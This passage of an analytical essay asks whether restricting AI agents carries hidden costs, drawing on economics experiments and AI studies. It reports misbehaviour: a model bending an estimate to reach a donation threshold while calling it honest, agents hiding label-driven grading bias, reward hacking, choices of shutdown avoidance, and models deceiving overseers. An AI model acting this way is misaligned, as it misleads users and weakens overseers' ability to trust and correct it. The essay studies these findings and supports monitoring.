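| Task only | 27.6 | 38.6 |
| Threats | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Trust | 48.0 | 48.2 |

The agent did significantly better on both measures with the trust prompt than with the bare task. But the prompt also contained a five-step debugging method and advice on handling uncertainty, so the agent may have done better because of these instructions. WUJI designed this prompt, chose the tasks and judged which faults counted as unmentioned. An earlier comparison in the same work has a more basic problem, because WUJI reports 51 unmentioned faults under the trust prompt but only 33 faults of all kinds.

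The threatened agent found slightly more faults than the agent that read only the task, though the difference was not significant. If threats had a hidden cost, the threatened agent should have found fewer. WUJI suggests that threats may have no effect because a language model has no career to protect.

Results from smaller models are less consistent. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a very small version of Qwen 3.5 used language suggesting shortcuts in 11 of 20 programming runs under a pressuring prompt and in none under a calm one. Yet it passed all the hidden tests in five of the pressured runs and only one of the calm runs. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a threat of punishment lowered the performance score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 5.11 to 4.99, even though its self-reported motivation before the task was higher than without the threat. An appeal to the purpose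 of the work also lowered the score, to 5.03, so the loss was not specific to hostile treatment.

Threats are different from control. The human experiments isolated distrust by changing who imposed the minimum while keeping the minimum the same. None of these prompt experiments does that. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that a language model's behaviour can change when someone rephrases a prompt without changing its meaning. If a model behaved differently when told "your principal requires this" than when told "the rules require this", the difference would therefore need to hold across many wordings before anyone could attribute it to distrust.

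Control may have a hidden cost even when it doesn't signal distrust, since Houser and colleagues found that people also responded badly to some fines that nobody had chosen to impose. An AI agent might likewise treat a required minimum as the target and stop there, without having formed any opinion of the principal. That would still be a cost of control, but explaining who set the minimum, or asking for the agent's consent, would not reduce it.

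### Doing less without the principal noticing

A principal who receives a confident answer may not know that the model could have given a better one. Betley and colleagues showed this with questions that are hard to check, such as how many spots all living giraffes have. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million spots, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimates as honest.

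The same problem appeared in more ordinary work. Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with the names of more capable models, and mostly did not tell the user that the labels had influenced them. The biases were often small, but they show that a model's output can change in ways the model does not disclose, as a hidden cost would require in practice.

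Economists usually recommend monitoring or incentives when a principal cannot see what the agent does, and *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies this advice to companies that adopt language models. The principal of an AI agent can also run it on the same job many times, with and without a restriction, and compare the results. An employer who tries this with one worker changes the worker, because she remembers how he treated her. An AI agent that starts each run with no memory of the last one avoids this problem, although it may still recognise that it is being tested.

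### Costs that are not hidden

In Falk and Kosfeld's game, control was free, but controlling an AI agent usually has drawbacks that have nothing to do with the agent's attitude. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists some of them: approvals take up a person's attention, staged actions take longer, and cautious checks sometimes reject legitimate actions.

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) measured such costs for programs that supervised an AI agent while it worked and could tell it to verify its results. A specialised decision model raised the cost of an attempt by 19 percent, fixed rules by 24 percent and a small language model by 47 percent. None of these supervisors improved the agent's success. Much of the extra cost came from longer runs, since the agent averaged 16.0 steps with the decision model and 13.3 without it. The supervisors could also have saved money by ending hopeless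 attempts, but they never did in 315 trials.

The extra work a manager asked an AI agent to do explains results like these more simply than the idea that the agent works badly because it is being watched. To find a hidden cost, the manager would first have to subtract such ordinary losses, as Nabi and colleagues did by enforcing the same cap without announcing it.

### Effects that enter through training

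A restriction might change how an AI agent behaves during the task it applies to, and that effect may end with the task. Distrust might also affect AI agents more slowly, through the text developers train them on. This effect would be present in every copy of the model, including copies that nobody restricts.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on text about badly behaved AI come to behave badly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on almost the same text, then gave them thousands of imaginary situations, each with an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. For two of the models, they had added documents about AI systems in situations like these, which made up about 1 percent of the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

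| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Text about bad behaviour had a modest effect that did not spread to other situations, while text about good behaviour had a large effect that did. All the models then went through the same further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, the model with added text about bad AI chose the harmful action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose it 9 percent of the time, and the ordinary model 34 percent. The effect of the text about bad AI did survive the further training in some other versions, where that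 text came only towards the end of the first stage.

Later work has not settled how durable such effects are. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), some researchers find that the effects persist through further training, while others find that they are weaker when a model has to resist active pressure.

These results give some support to Luhmann's idea that distrust confirms itself, but through imitation rather than resentment. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on descriptions of how AI systems behave, and they came to behave similarly. They resemble the conformists in Sliwka's model, who copy what they believe other people do, more than the workers who felt insulted by a minimum. However, the added documents described AI systems acting well or badly, and the researchers did not compare text about trusted systems with text about restricted ones. Restricting AI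 agents does not in itself produce text that describes them behaving badly.

However, the meaning a model learns to attach to an action can matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that separated reward hacking from being bad removed the wider misbehaviour. A developer might similarly teach a model that restrictions are routine precautions rather than signs of hostility. The experiment did not test restrictions, so this is a guess.

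### The case for extending trust

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go beyond lifting restrictions and propose that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They expect such systems to have goals that conflict with human ones, and argue that a system would have little reason to cooperate with people if they could switch it off at will and it could own nothing. Profiting from trade would give it a reason to cooperate, because it would lose those profits if the trade ended.

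This argument relies on AI agents' self-interest rather than their gratitude for trust. It holds only if they will work towards something that a contract can offer. Salib and Goldstein also worked with Wang on models' preferences between tasks, and stable preferences would be a first step. But the models Zhou and Ackerman tested produced no better work when success brought about an outcome the models preferred. If that holds generally, today's models would not respond to a contract in the way the proposal requires, although Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with more capable systems.

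In the constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a formal version of this for personal AI agents that keep their memory and identity across many tasks. Such an agent would gain or lose permissions according to its verified results, much as the employers in Bartling and colleagues' study gave discretion to workers with a good record. The proposal explicitly does not claim that AI agents have needs or feelings.

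In this arrangement, monitoring comes before trust and makes it possible. This is not a reason to leave a new AI agent unrestricted in the hope that it will respond better. A good record may show only that the agent behaved well while it expected checks, and a new version of the model may not behave like the one that was checked. Employers face these problems to a lesser degree.

### Doubts about human incentives

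Gabison and Xian question whether ideas about principals and agents fit language models. To change an AI agent's incentives, a principal has to know what motivates it or assume that it responds as a person would. They also point out that an agency relationship normally requires both sides to agree, and that language models cannot give real consent. Without such an agreement, it is hard to see how control could break the "psychological contract" on which Frey based his theory of crowding out.

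*Incentive-Responsive Agents* supports part of this doubt. In 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks, persuasive wording had no detectable effect on success. A policy that changed the resources available for a task raised success on the hardest kind from 60 to 100 percent, at almost five times the cost. More computing power can solve harder problems by itself, so this improvement does not require any motivation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that telling models about a performance measure made little difference unless it changed the rewards in the task. However, Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort worked, so a direct request for better work can matter.

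The law gives principals another reason to monitor. Gabison and Xian explain that under American law, someone who fails to supervise an agent with reasonable care may be liable if the agent harms others. They also warn that models may flatter, manipulate or deceive the people who oversee them. A principal who stops checking to show trust may therefore have to pay for damage he would have prevented, and a court is unlikely to accept his wish to show trust as an excuse.

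### When rare harms outweigh ordinary losses

The worst an agent could do in Falk and Kosfeld's game was to give nothing, which left the principal with no earnings but no losses either. An AI agent with access to a company's systems can cause damage worth far more than the task. The break-even condition then needs another term. Let *L* be the average amount that control costs the principal on an ordinary task, after subtracting any disciplining gain. Let *H* be the size of a rare harm, and let *p*_free and *p*_control be its probability per task without and with control. Control pays when

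(*p*_free − *p*_control)*H* > *L*

Suppose a task is worth $10 and control reduces its value by $1. Without control, the AI agent causes $1 million of damage once in 100,000 tasks, and control prevents nine out of ten such accidents. Control then saves an average of $9 per task and costs $1. Even if it halved the task's value, as it halved the principal's earnings in C5, it would cost $5 per task and still be worthwhile.

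The principal could easily reach the wrong conclusion from experience. If he ran 10,000 tasks without control, he would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no accident. He would notice the dollar he lost on every controlled task but not the nine he saved. Almost all the human experiments compare average output with and without control, which is a poor way to evaluate a precaution against rare events.

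More freedom may also increase the risk faster than it increases the benefit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* assumes that the risk of an incident grows with the square of an agent's authority, so an agent at level 4 would be four times as risky as one at level 2. Nobody has measured this relationship, but it illustrates why a principal might extend trust in small steps even to an agent with a good record.

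By the same arithmetic, restrictions could do more harm than good if they made AI agents even slightly more likely to cause serious harm, for example because training had taught them to treat restrictions as hostile. In the example, an increase from one accident in 100,000 tasks to two would cost $10 per task, as much as the task is worth. The experiments on training text make such an effect conceivable, but they measured choices in imaginary situations and did not vary whether anyone restricted the model. A study of ordinary output would miss this hidden cost as well as the benefit.
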